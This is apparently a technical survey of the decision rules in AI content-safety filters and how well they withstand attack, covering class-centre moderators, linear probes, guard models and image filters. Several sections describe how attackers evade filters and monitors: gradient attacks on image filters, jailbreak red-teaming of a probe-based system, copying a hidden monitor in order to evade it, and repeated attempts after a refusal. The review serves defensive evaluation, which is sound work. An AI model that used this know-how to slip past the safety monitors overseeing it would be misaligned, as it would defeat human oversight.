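Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, checked three toxicity classifiers they had built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the feature vectors of 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest score that each classifier's linear head gives anywhere in each box. For every classifier, the boxes contained points that the head would pass. The result is less alarming because the classifiers already missed some of the texts used to draw the boxes, so some boxes were certain to contain such points.

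They also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful features and calculated that the head would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the precision they report at that threshold implies that it also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts. These percentages don't guarantee robustness to attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and doesn't draw them from a distribution. The analysis also leaves out the encoder, so it gives no bound on how far rewording a text can move its features.

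Other certificates apply to the text itself but cover only narrow kinds of change. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies a text classifier against a limited number of token replacements, and *CERT-ED* (2024) also covers insertions and deletions. Erase-and-Check, a defence for chatbots, checks both the full prompt and shortened versions of it. If it detects a harmful prompt on its own, it is guaranteed to detect the same prompt with a short adversarial suffix added. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that this guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who presents the whole request as the words of an invented character, because there is no suffix to erase.

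## How well do class-centre rules work in content-safety filters?

Class-centre rules work well in filters that use a chatbot's internal features. One such filter, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), roughly matches the strongest guard models of similar size on fixed benchmarks and takes far less compute to train and run. However, a linear rule trained on the same features has most of these advantages, and it did better overall than a simpler centre rule in an independent test.

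### The rules that filters use

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to write a verdict. The prompt template in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* contains the unsafe categories, then the conversation, and an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. The last layer of a language model is a softmax head with one class for every token in its vocabulary. If we keep only the two verdict words, a guard model is a two-class softmax head on a very large encoder.

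An operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. If the score were calibrated, about 80% of prompts with a score of 0.8 would be unsafe, but *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, finds no clear evidence of calibration. Many commercial moderation services return no score.

Guard models take a lot of compute to train. The first stage of training in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned all eight billion weights of a Llama model on 127,000 examples, using eight data-centre GPUs.

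A linear probe needs much less computation. It is a small linear classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on the features that the chatbot computes while reading the prompt, and it leaves the chatbot unchanged. With two classes, logistic regression is a softmax head. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared such a probe with Llama Guard 3 at a false-positive rate of 3%. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 64% for the probe. But the probe caught 60% of prompt injections hidden in material such as emails, compared with 27% for Llama Guard.

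Some image filters store a vector for each forbidden concept. The safety checker distributed with the image generator Stable Diffusion works this way. Its encoder, CLIP, learned to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. The filter blocks a picture if the cosine similarity between its features $h$ and any concept vector $c_j$ exceeds that concept's threshold $t_j$:

$$\max_j \left(\frac{c_j^\top h}{\|c_j\|\,\|h\|} - t_j\right) > 0$$

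Adding a concept to this filter takes only a new vector and a threshold. The filter blocks pictures whose features fall within a cone of directions around any concept's vector. Unlike a nearest-centre rule, it has no safe centre, so an attacker only has to move a picture's features out of every cone, not close to those of ordinary pictures.

### How MLPM works

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compute class centres at every layer of a chatbot's language model. For layer $l$, they take the output of the feed-forward block at the prompt's last token and average it over the safe and the unsafe training prompts, which gives the centres $\mu_s^l$ and $\mu_u^l$. Both classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma^l$. Gaussian discriminant analysis, which treats the classes as Gaussian clouds of the same shape, then gives the layer's probability that the prompt is unsafe:

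$$P^l = \frac{e^{-d_u^2/2}}{e^{-d_u^2/2}+e^{-d_s^2/2}}$$

where $d_u$ and $d_s$ are the Mahalanobis distances to the two centres.

The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign and doesn't square the distances, so it would give the higher probability to the class with the more distant centre. In the earlier example with correlated features, the input (1,3) was 5 units from the safe centre and 3 from the unsafe one. The printed formula gives it a 0.12 probability of being unsafe, while the standard form gives 0.9997. The formula is probably misprinted, because the paper's estimate of memory use is based on a weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant for each class, which fits only squared distances.

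With squared distances, each layer's log-odds are linear in the features:

$$\ln\frac{P^l}{1-P^l} = \tfrac12\big(d_s^2-d_u^2\big) = (\mu_u^l-\mu_s^l)^\top(\Sigma^l)^{-1}\Big(h^l-\frac{\mu_u^l+\mu_s^l}{2}\Big)$$

Each layer's rule is thus a linear probe whose weights come from a formula instead of gradient descent.

MLPM combines the layers by a weighted sum of their probabilities:

$$\text{MLPM}(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l w^l P^l\Big)$$

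where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training the weights $w^l$ includes a penalty on their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. On Mistral the filter relied mostly on middle layers, and on OLMo2 on the last ones. (The formula has no constant term. The code presumably adds one, since with positive weights alone the result could never fall below 0.5.)

MLPM sums probabilities across layers, so no layer can contribute more than its weight, however extreme its features are. This also makes the filter nonlinear overall, whereas summing log-odds would make it a single linear head on the joined features of all layers.

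### Accuracy compared with guard models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags). The table also shows the average share of prompts flagged in seven harmless datasets. I calculated the last row from the dataset sizes.

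| Filter | Average F1 | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2-7B | 90.18 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard | 88.93 | 1.3 |
| MLPM on Llama-8B | 88.30 | 0.8 |
| MLPM on Mistral-7B | 87.55 | 1.1 |
| MLPM on Qwen3-8B | 85.95 | 0.7 |
| Granite Guardian | 85.62 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.56 | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 73.10 | 0.0 |
| Flagging every prompt | 70.8 | 100 |

MLPM beats WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison, on one of these four chatbots. Its average lead across the eight benchmarks is 1.25 points, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from ToxicChat, where MLPM scores 76.5 and WildGuard 70.1. Averaged over the other seven benchmarks, the lead is half a point.

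This average penalises false positives very little, as the last row shows. Two of the eight benchmarks contain no harmless prompts. A third, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so flagging every prompt gets an F1 of 95.0 there, slightly more than MLPM's 94.7 on Llama. Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma flagged no prompts in the harmless datasets, so a lower threshold might have raised their F1 considerably.

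The false-positive rate of about 1% also depends on which datasets were used. Several contain exam questions, school mathematics or code, which are easy to tell from harmful requests. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, MLPM flagged 1.5% of prompts with OLMo2 and 3.9% with Llama.

Results from Sai and colleagues allow a rough comparison of MLPM with a newer guard, CoLaGuard, which reasons in internal vectors instead of written text. The version of CoLaGuard built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 84.2 on five of the same benchmarks. On those five, MLPM averages 83.0 on a Llama model of the same size, and 83.8 if its training data also includes ToxicChat and Aegis, two datasets that CoLaGuard was also trained on. Fine-tuning the whole model therefore seems to gain very little on these benchmarks.

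Chrabąszcz and colleagues also measured the effect on the chatbot's answers, using WildGuard to judge them. When Llama refused every prompt that MLPM flagged, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 36.21% to 15.52%, while false refusals rose from 2.54% to 5.93%. In the test set of 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, this was 156 fewer harmful answers and 32 more false refusals. For Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 78.25% to 15.92%.

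The jailbreaks in these benchmarks are static attack sets, so a high F1 shows only that MLPM recognises known kinds of attack.

### Does the accuracy come from the rule?

The comparison with guard models can't answer this, because guards differ from MLPM in their encoders, their training and often their data as well as their decision rule. Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide a better test by fitting different classifiers to features from the same chatbot. The table shows average F1 on the eight benchmarks:

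| Rule | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean centres, last layer | 77.17 | 77.39 | 83.61 | 74.97 |
| Logistic regression | 84.51 | 84.32 | 86.82 | 84.36 |
| Mahalanobis centres, last layer | 86.25 | 84.18 | 89.44 | 85.36 |
| Euclidean centres, several layers | 83.73 | 80.38 | 85.74 | 78.96 |
| Mahalanobis centres, several layers | 88.30 | 87.55 | 90.18 | 85.95 |

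The plain nearest-centre rule is 3 to 9 points worse than logistic regression. With Mahalanobis distance, the rule is 1.0 to 2.6 points better than logistic regression on three of the chatbots and equal to it on Mistral. Using several layers adds another 0.6 to 3.4 points.

The second and third rows both describe linear rules, so the gap between them comes from how each method fits its weights, not from the use of distance as such. Logistic regression might have done better with stronger regularisation, which limits the size of its weights and matters when there are thousands of features.

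MLPM's lead over two earlier filters that use a chatbot's activations is also uncertain. One, by Abdelnabi and co-authors, uses a linear probe. The other, by Ayub and Majumdar, appears to use an ensemble of decision trees, since its scores closely match those listed for such ensembles. On OLMo2, the better of the two scores 87.35 in the paper's main results but 89.37 in an appendix. MLPM leads by 2.8 points using the first figure and 0.8 using the second.

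The chatbot's safety training affects scores more than switching from logistic regression to Mahalanobis centres does. MLPM scored 79.99 on OLMo2-7B before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones, and 90.18 afterwards.

### An independent test

Fomin tested a single-layer version of the centre rule, called Latent Prototype Moderation, on Llama-3.1-8B using 17 datasets. For each dataset, Fomin trained the rules on the other 16, so a rule couldn't succeed by learning the style of the dataset it was tested on. Logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets to 0.912 when they didn't.

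The centre rule labelled 76.0% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. The entire deficit comes from two prompt-injection datasets, BIPIA (32.0% for the centre rule against 63.1% for logistic regression) and LLMail (34.0% against 71.4%). Over the other 15 datasets together, the centre rule did better, at about 89.5% against 86.7%.

Fomin concludes that detecting embedded instructions requires a learned boundary. The centre rule may also have done poorly at this because it had only one malicious centre. An email with one hidden instruction may have features much closer to those of ordinary emails than to those of a request for bomb-making advice.

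The centre rule also had a lower false-positive rate, flagging about 3.1% of prompts across the five entirely harmless datasets, compared with about 6.8% for logistic regression. Lowering the centre rule's threshold until it also flagged 6.8% of these prompts would have caught more attacks. That would probably not close a gap of more than 30 points on the injection datasets, but it could change the overall ranking.

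### Cost and training data

MLPM needs little computation or memory beyond what the chatbot already uses. On Llama-8B, running it over all layers took about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt, while the chatbot needed about 40 milliseconds to read a 256-token prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues put its memory use at about 768 kilobytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a typical guard model. It needs so little because it reuses the chatbot's features, and the same is true of a linear probe. Both methods require access to the chatbot's internals, which companies that rent a chatbot through a web interface usually don't have. They could instead use a small separate classifier, such as the encoder in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, which averages an F1 of 82.9 on that paper's benchmarks.

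MLPM also needs little training data. With 1,000 examples, its F1 was 1.9 to 3.1 points lower than with the full training set, depending on the chatbot. With only 100 examples, its F1 was still 79 to 86. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a ridge-type estimate to get an invertible covariance matrix from so few examples. In its simplest form, this estimate adds a constant to the matrix's diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the rule comes to plain Euclidean distance.

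The evidence that centre rules need less data than other methods is weaker. With 1,000 examples on OLMo2, MLPM scored 87.07 and an earlier activation-based filter scored 87.19. On the other three chatbots, MLPM led by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

### Changing the policy

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, points out that changing a guard model's policy means collecting new training data and fine-tuning the model again. With a centre rule, the operator can simply recompute an average. If a class has $N$ examples with mean $\mu$, adding $m$ examples with mean $\nu$ gives

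$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{m}{N+m}\,(\nu-\mu)$$

Recomputing the average is easy but may have little effect. If the unsafe class has 1,000 examples and the operator adds 50 from a newly banned category, the centre moves less than 5% of the way towards the average of the new examples, so the filter could still pass most prompts in that category.

A separate centre for the new category would work better. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried a version of MLPM with one safe class and 14 categories of harm. It distinguished safe from unsafe prompts with 81 to 85% accuracy and assigned the right class in about 65 to 67% of cases. To permit one of the categories, an operator should relabel its centre as safe instead of deleting it, because prompts near a deleted centre go to the next nearest one, which may belong to another kind of harm.

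Other designs can adapt quickly too. Refitting a linear probe on stored features takes little compute. Guard-model prompts usually list the unsafe categories, so an operator can edit the list, though the model may not follow the new list reliably. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes training compact guard models on a small, carefully filtered set of examples with written reasoning, partly so that they adapt better to new policies.

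### Filters that retrieve stored examples

A retrieval-based filter keeps individual examples instead of averaging them, so a new example takes effect without moving any centre. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes one such method, RAR, which adds labelled harmful documents to a chatbot's search database. If a user's request retrieves one of them, the system can refuse the request without any change to the model's weights.

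kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and co-authors introduced in 2026, is closer to MLPM. It stores only 50 allowed and 50 forbidden prompts. At each of nine layers, it finds the 13 stored prompts whose last-token features are most similar to those of the new prompt, and lets them vote. Closer neighbours get more weight, and so do layers that separate the two classes better. A second vote uses a small separate text encoder.

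Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on Aegis 2.0, a moderation dataset, and found that it worked much worse on long prompts. For prompts of up to 256 tokens, the AUROC of the vote based on the chatbot's features was 0.78 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.71 with Gemma-4-E4B. For prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, it fell to 0.59 and 0.52 (guessing would score 0.5). One cause is that last-token features shift with prompt length, so long prompts don't resemble stored short ones. On another dataset, the average features of allowed prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the stored average when the prompts were short, but only 0.26 when they were long.

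Storing a second set of 50 long prompts per class raised the average AUROC on long prompts from 0.55 to 0.72. Also scoring the features at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.83. MLPM also uses last-token features, so its centres could drift in the same way. An operator who expects long documents should test MLPM on them and, if necessary, compute separate centres for long prompts.

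## Do the advantages hold against adaptive attacks on content-safety filters?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by fitting a softmax head and a nearest-centre rule to the same safety encoder, then attacking each one with inputs designed to fool it. The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect a large advantage for the nearest-centre rule, and most of it can't separate the effect of the decision rule from other differences between filters.

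### Two rules on one text encoder

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, come closest to answering this question. They fine-tuned a small sentence encoder to give texts with the same safety label similar features and texts with different labels dissimilar ones. Using these features, they compared logistic regression with a rule that assigns each text to the class of the nearest centre by cosine distance. Each class had several centres, which they found with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors.

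The centre rule's AUROC was up to 0.017 lower than logistic regression's on three benchmarks and 0.006 higher on the fourth. This is a weak result for the centre rule, because the fine-tuning directly trained the cosine similarities it uses. These benchmarks also use static sets of jailbreaks, like those used to test MLPM.

One result looks much better for the centre rule. On conversations with several turns, where a filter blocks the whole conversation if it flags any turn, the centre rule judged 89.3% correctly and logistic regression 63.4%. But logistic regression had flagged every single conversation. Qiu and Li had set both thresholds on complete prompts, and the thresholds didn't suit conversations that the filter scores turn by turn. The table shows both kinds of error at three stages of the encoder's fine-tuning, in per cent:

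| Stage | Logistic regression, harmful missed | Logistic regression, harmless blocked | Centre rule, harmful missed | Centre rule, harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Second to last | 1.9 | 30.5 | 4.2 | 37.8 |
| Last | 0.0 | 100.0 | 4.2 | 22.0 |

At the second-to-last stage, logistic regression had lower rates of both errors. The large gap at the last stage therefore depends mostly on where the thresholds happened to fall.

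The same problem affects Qiu and Li's claim that the centre rule is more robust to unfamiliar data. When they fitted both rules on one benchmark and tested them on another, the centre rule was 1.6 points more accurate on average. It blocked fewer harmless inputs (32.6% versus 47.3%) but missed more harmful ones (26.1% versus 16.7%). AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, differed by only 0.0055.

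### White-box attacks on image filters

Image filters have been tested against an attacker with full access. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 safe and unsafe pictures and attacked seven filters. Two of these, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and Q16, decide by comparing CLIP features with stored vectors. Q16 has two learned text vectors, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable pictures, so it is close to a nearest-centre rule with trained centres. MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector use trained heads on CLIP features, NudeNet is an image network without CLIP, and LLaVA and InstructBLIP are vision-language models that answer in words.

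The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the usual 8/255. For each filter, Qu and colleagues used 500 images that it had labelled correctly, and repeated the test three times. The table shows the percentage of real-world photographs that the filters still labelled correctly:

| Filter | Decision | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
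| Q16 | Two learned vectors | 49.7 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | Stored concept vectors | 60.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| MultiHeaded | Trained heads | 70.7 | 32.1 | 0.1 |
| NSFW_Detector | Trained head | 60.3 | 42.3 | 0.1 |
| NudeNet | Trained network | 10.5 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA | Written answer | 78.4 | 45.8 | 71.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Written answer | 62.1 | 16.3 | 47.2 |

Comparing features with stored vectors didn't protect the first two filters. But PGD reduced the accuracy of all five conventional filters to almost zero, so the PGD results can't show which rule is harder to fool. Under DeepFool, the two filters with stored vectors did worse than the two with trained heads. That counts slightly against class centres, although these filters also differ in their training data and definitions of unsafe content. A perturbation limit small enough to leave each filter around half its accuracy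 would be more informative.

PGD overstates the robustness of the vision-language models. They look far more robust than Q16 under PGD, but DeepFool fooled them more often under the same limit, so PGD must have missed many images that it could have altered successfully. Their true robust accuracy is at most 45.8% for LLaVA and 16.3% for InstructBLIP. Qu and colleagues also report an average over all perturbations, including random noise, which makes hardly any image fail. This raises Q16's average to 41.7%, although its accuracy under PGD is only 0.2%.

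Fine-tuning LLaVA on the benchmark's own training images raised its accuracy under PGD to 92.6%, measured on test images that it had labelled correctly before the attack. The size of the gain is surprising because the training set contained no adversarial images. Gradient masking may explain it. Training a model to give one of a few fixed answers can make it so confident that the attack gets almost no gradient. A query-only attack would help to check this.

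These figures also combine both kinds of error, since an attack counts as successful if it makes a filter pass an unsafe picture or block a safe one.

### A defence that uses clusters

In 2022, Silva, Das and colleagues, in *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification*, tested a defence for image filters on social networks that makes heavier use of class structure. It has three stages:

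1. Train an ordinary network, divide each class's feature vectors into clusters with k-means, and record each cluster's mean and covariance.
2. Train a second network adversarially, with an extra penalty on the Mahalanobis distance between an attacked image's features and the cluster of the original image.
3. Use the second network to find the cluster nearest to an incoming image, rebuild the image's fine detail from patterns in that cluster's clean images, and pass the repaired image to the filter.

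The distance to a cluster only determines which patterns the third stage uses. An ordinary trained classifier then classifies the input, so even a strong result wouldn't show that a nearest-centre decision is more robust.

The test data had five classes: neutral pictures, harmless drawings, explicit drawings, pornography and suggestive pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent with and without the repair step. The ResNet-50 had adversarial training and the AlexNet didn't.

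| Filter | Repair | Unaltered | Carlini–Wagner | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 86.9 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 83.9 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| AlexNet | No | 94.2 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 5.8 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 94.2 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 80.8 |

The attacker in these tests knew the filter but not the repair step. Silva and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't get gradients through that step, but Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for steps of this kind. The table therefore shows how well the defence repairs images from an attacker who is unaware of it, but not how well it would resist one who has studied it.

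Silva and colleagues may also have tested very few images. Nine of the sixteen published accuracies are multiples of 1/52, truncated to two decimals. That would be unlikely if they had used the whole test set of about 50,000 images, and it suggests that many of the figures come from 52 images or a small multiple of that. With 52 images, an accuracy of 82.7% has a standard error of about 5 points. The gain under DeepFool is far too large to be chance, but the smaller gains under BIM are uncertain.

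Silva and colleagues tested the cluster penalty on its own with white-box attacks, but only on CIFAR-10. For networks trained from scratch, adding the penalty raised accuracy under PGD from 65.6% to 67.0% but lowered accuracy under Carlini–Wagner from 52.3% to 39.7%. For networks that started from adversarially trained weights, both figures rose by less than a percentage point. Training used PGD, so the penalty may have helped slightly against the attack used in training while making the network weaker against another.

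### Linear probes against human attackers

The text filter that has had the most thorough adversarial testing uses linear rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter, which stops Anthropic's chatbot Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's internal features at every layer while Claude writes its answer. The probe sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a separate fine-tuned language model. The final score weights the probe's and the language model's scores nearly equally.

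Softmax has an unusual role in this probe. The probe averages its scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at each position $t$. Its training loss then weights the positions of a conversation by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. With $\tau=1$, positions with scores of −4, 0 and 4 get weights of 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.982. The softmax therefore compares positions within a conversation, whereas a softmax head compares classes. The decision itself is still a linear score and a threshold, as in logistic regression.

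The weighting keeps the probe from learning to flag harmless text in harmful conversations, which can begin with a lot of it even though each training conversation has a single label. A centre rule would have a similar problem. Suppose 80% of the tokens in harmful conversations have the same average features as harmless text. The harmful centre, averaged over all tokens, then lies only a fifth of the way from the safe centre to the average features of the other 20%, and the midpoint boundary lies only a tenth of the way. The direction between the centres is still right, but the operator would have to raise the threshold a lot to avoid constant false alarms.

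Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 stored jailbreak conversations, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the weighting or the smoothing let more attacks through, and removing both let through the most. All the probe versions are linear rules on the same chatbot's features, so how an engineer fits the weights can matter a lot even when the rule's form stays the same.

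Red-teamers then tried to break the whole system for money, making about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The red-teamers found one, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier system without a probe. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the counts are too small to show a difference between the systems. If both were equally vulnerable per attempt, the newer one would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The questions, the rewards and the chatbot behind the filter also changed between the two tests.

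These attackers could adapt to every refusal, so this was a much harder test than a static set. But they attacked the probe and the language model together and had no access to gradients, so the result doesn't show how robust the probe is by itself. The test also didn't include a version with class centres.

Test results for single monitors have varied widely. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on a language model's internal features blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 from an adaptive attack. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a safety probe for an image generator stayed robust against attacks designed to fool it. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and co-authors, whose adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A centre rule with one centre per class would, like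 a linear probe, draw a flat boundary through the same features, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to withstand attacks that defeat a linear probe completely.

### What carries over from image classification

Most of the results for image classifiers should apply to image filters, because attackers can change pixels in the same way whatever the classes are. UnsafeBench shows that small changes fool ordinary image filters just as they fool ordinary image classifiers. Evaluators also risk mistaking a weak attack's failure for robustness, especially when a filter feeds squared distances into softmax, as the Max-Mahalanobis network did.

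The advantages carry over much less to text. An attacker can move a prompt's features any distance by rewording it, so a larger margin in feature space may offer little protection. The main constraint on the attacker is that the chatbot must still give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues include this constraint in their test by requiring answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. They also found that disguising requests made answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one kind of disguise and to 32.3% with another. A text filter can therefore be useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as the prompts that evade it get poor answers.

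People attacking a text filter often see only whether their request passed. They can't use the filter's gradients, so a rule that resists PGD only because it masks gradients gives no protection against them. Two rules with the same decision boundary would pass and block the same requests, so these attackers would find them equally easy to fool.

Hiding the filter may not help much either. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) considers attackers who know how a monitor works but can't access or query it. They can build their own copy and practise evading that. If the monitor is public and has no random component, the copy is exact, so whatever evades the copy also evades the original. This applies to both class means and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, since each gives practically the same rule for the same features and labels.

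An attacker can also try again after a refusal. If a filter detects 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. At 97% detection, it is 46%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a rule that misses one prompt tends to miss similar ones, but it makes sense to report how the attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts, as well as the success rate for a single attempt.

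Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 counts any of the nine wrong labels as a failure, but someone attacking a content-safety filter usually needs one particular error, which is for the filter to let harmful content through. Lowering the blocking threshold makes that error rarer.

### Matching the thresholds

A fair comparison has to start with equal false-positive rates. Suppose two filters use the same encoder and measure features along the same line, so their boundaries are parallel. Harmless inputs have a mean of 0 on this line and harmful ones have a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attack moves harmful inputs 1.5 units towards the harmless ones.

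| Filter | Threshold | Harmless blocked | Harmful detected | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 57% |
| Strict | 1.64 | 5% | 99% | 80% |

The strict filter uses the same rule as the other filter, with a lower threshold. Its 23-point advantage in robustness disappears when both filters have the same false-positive rate.

The two rules' false-positive rates have to match closely. If the tester sets a threshold for 1% false positives on 10,000 harmless inputs, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.8% and 1.2%. In this example, detection under attack would then be between 54% and 60%, a range about as wide as the differences that researchers report between rules. With 100,000 harmless inputs, the detection range shrinks to 56–58%. Using the same harmless inputs for both rules also helps, because part of the error cancels.

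The harmless inputs should resemble the traffic the filter will receive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Attacking both rules equally well

Both rules should use the same frozen encoder and training examples. Most centre rules with one centre per class reduce to a linear score, so the same attack code can lower either rule's score without passing through softmax. Only the weights differ, so neither rule gets an advantage from the scale of its gradients. Rules with several centres need a separate attack run towards each safe centre, and rules with hard steps need stand-in models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) uses such models in its Mixed Surrogate Attack.

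The tester should then try each set of attacked inputs on the other rule as well. Suppose the detection rates, in per cent, come out like this:

| Attack optimised for | Softmax head | Centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax head | 60 | 78 |
| Centre rule | 74 | 65 |

The class-centre rule leads by 18 points when both rules face only the attack on the softmax head, but by 5 points when each faces the attack designed for it. Testing each rule on the inputs optimised against the other can also reveal a faulty attack. If the centre rule detected 85% of the inputs optimised against it but only 78% of those optimised against the softmax head, the attack on the centre rule would need more work. For the final figure, a harmful input should count as detected only if the rule catches every version of it.

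Testers can also check for gradient masking with a query-only attack, which uses only the filter's pass or block decisions and matches what many real attackers can do. Each attack must get the same number of gradient steps, random starts, queries or hours of human work against both rules. For text, testers must also confirm that each altered prompt still gets a harmful and useful answer.

Another check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change an input. The attack could then turn any image into an ordinary safe photograph, so detection should fall to zero. The equivalent for text is to drop the requirement that the prompt stays harmful. If the filter still detects some inputs, the attack is failing to find solutions that exist, so its results at smaller limits aren't reliable.

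### How many inputs?

To tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 65%, with an 80% chance of finding the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of attacked inputs per rule is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.60\times0.40+0.65\times0.35\big)}{(0.65-0.60)^2} \approx 1470$$

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

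Starting both attacks from the same harmful inputs reduces this number, because only the inputs on which the rules disagree affect the comparison. If 10% of the inputs are detected only by the centre rule and 5% only by the softmax head, about 470 inputs are enough. Using the same inputs does not reduce the number if the two rules' failures are unrelated.

Variants of the same request add less information than the same number of different requests. If each request has ten variants whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs 3.7 times as many inputs, or about 5,440 per rule without pairing. Existing adaptive tests of text filters are much smaller. With 300 independent prompts per rule, the smallest gap a study could reliably detect above a rate of 60% is about 11 points. With 100, the number Derya and Sunar used for each attack, it is about 18 points.
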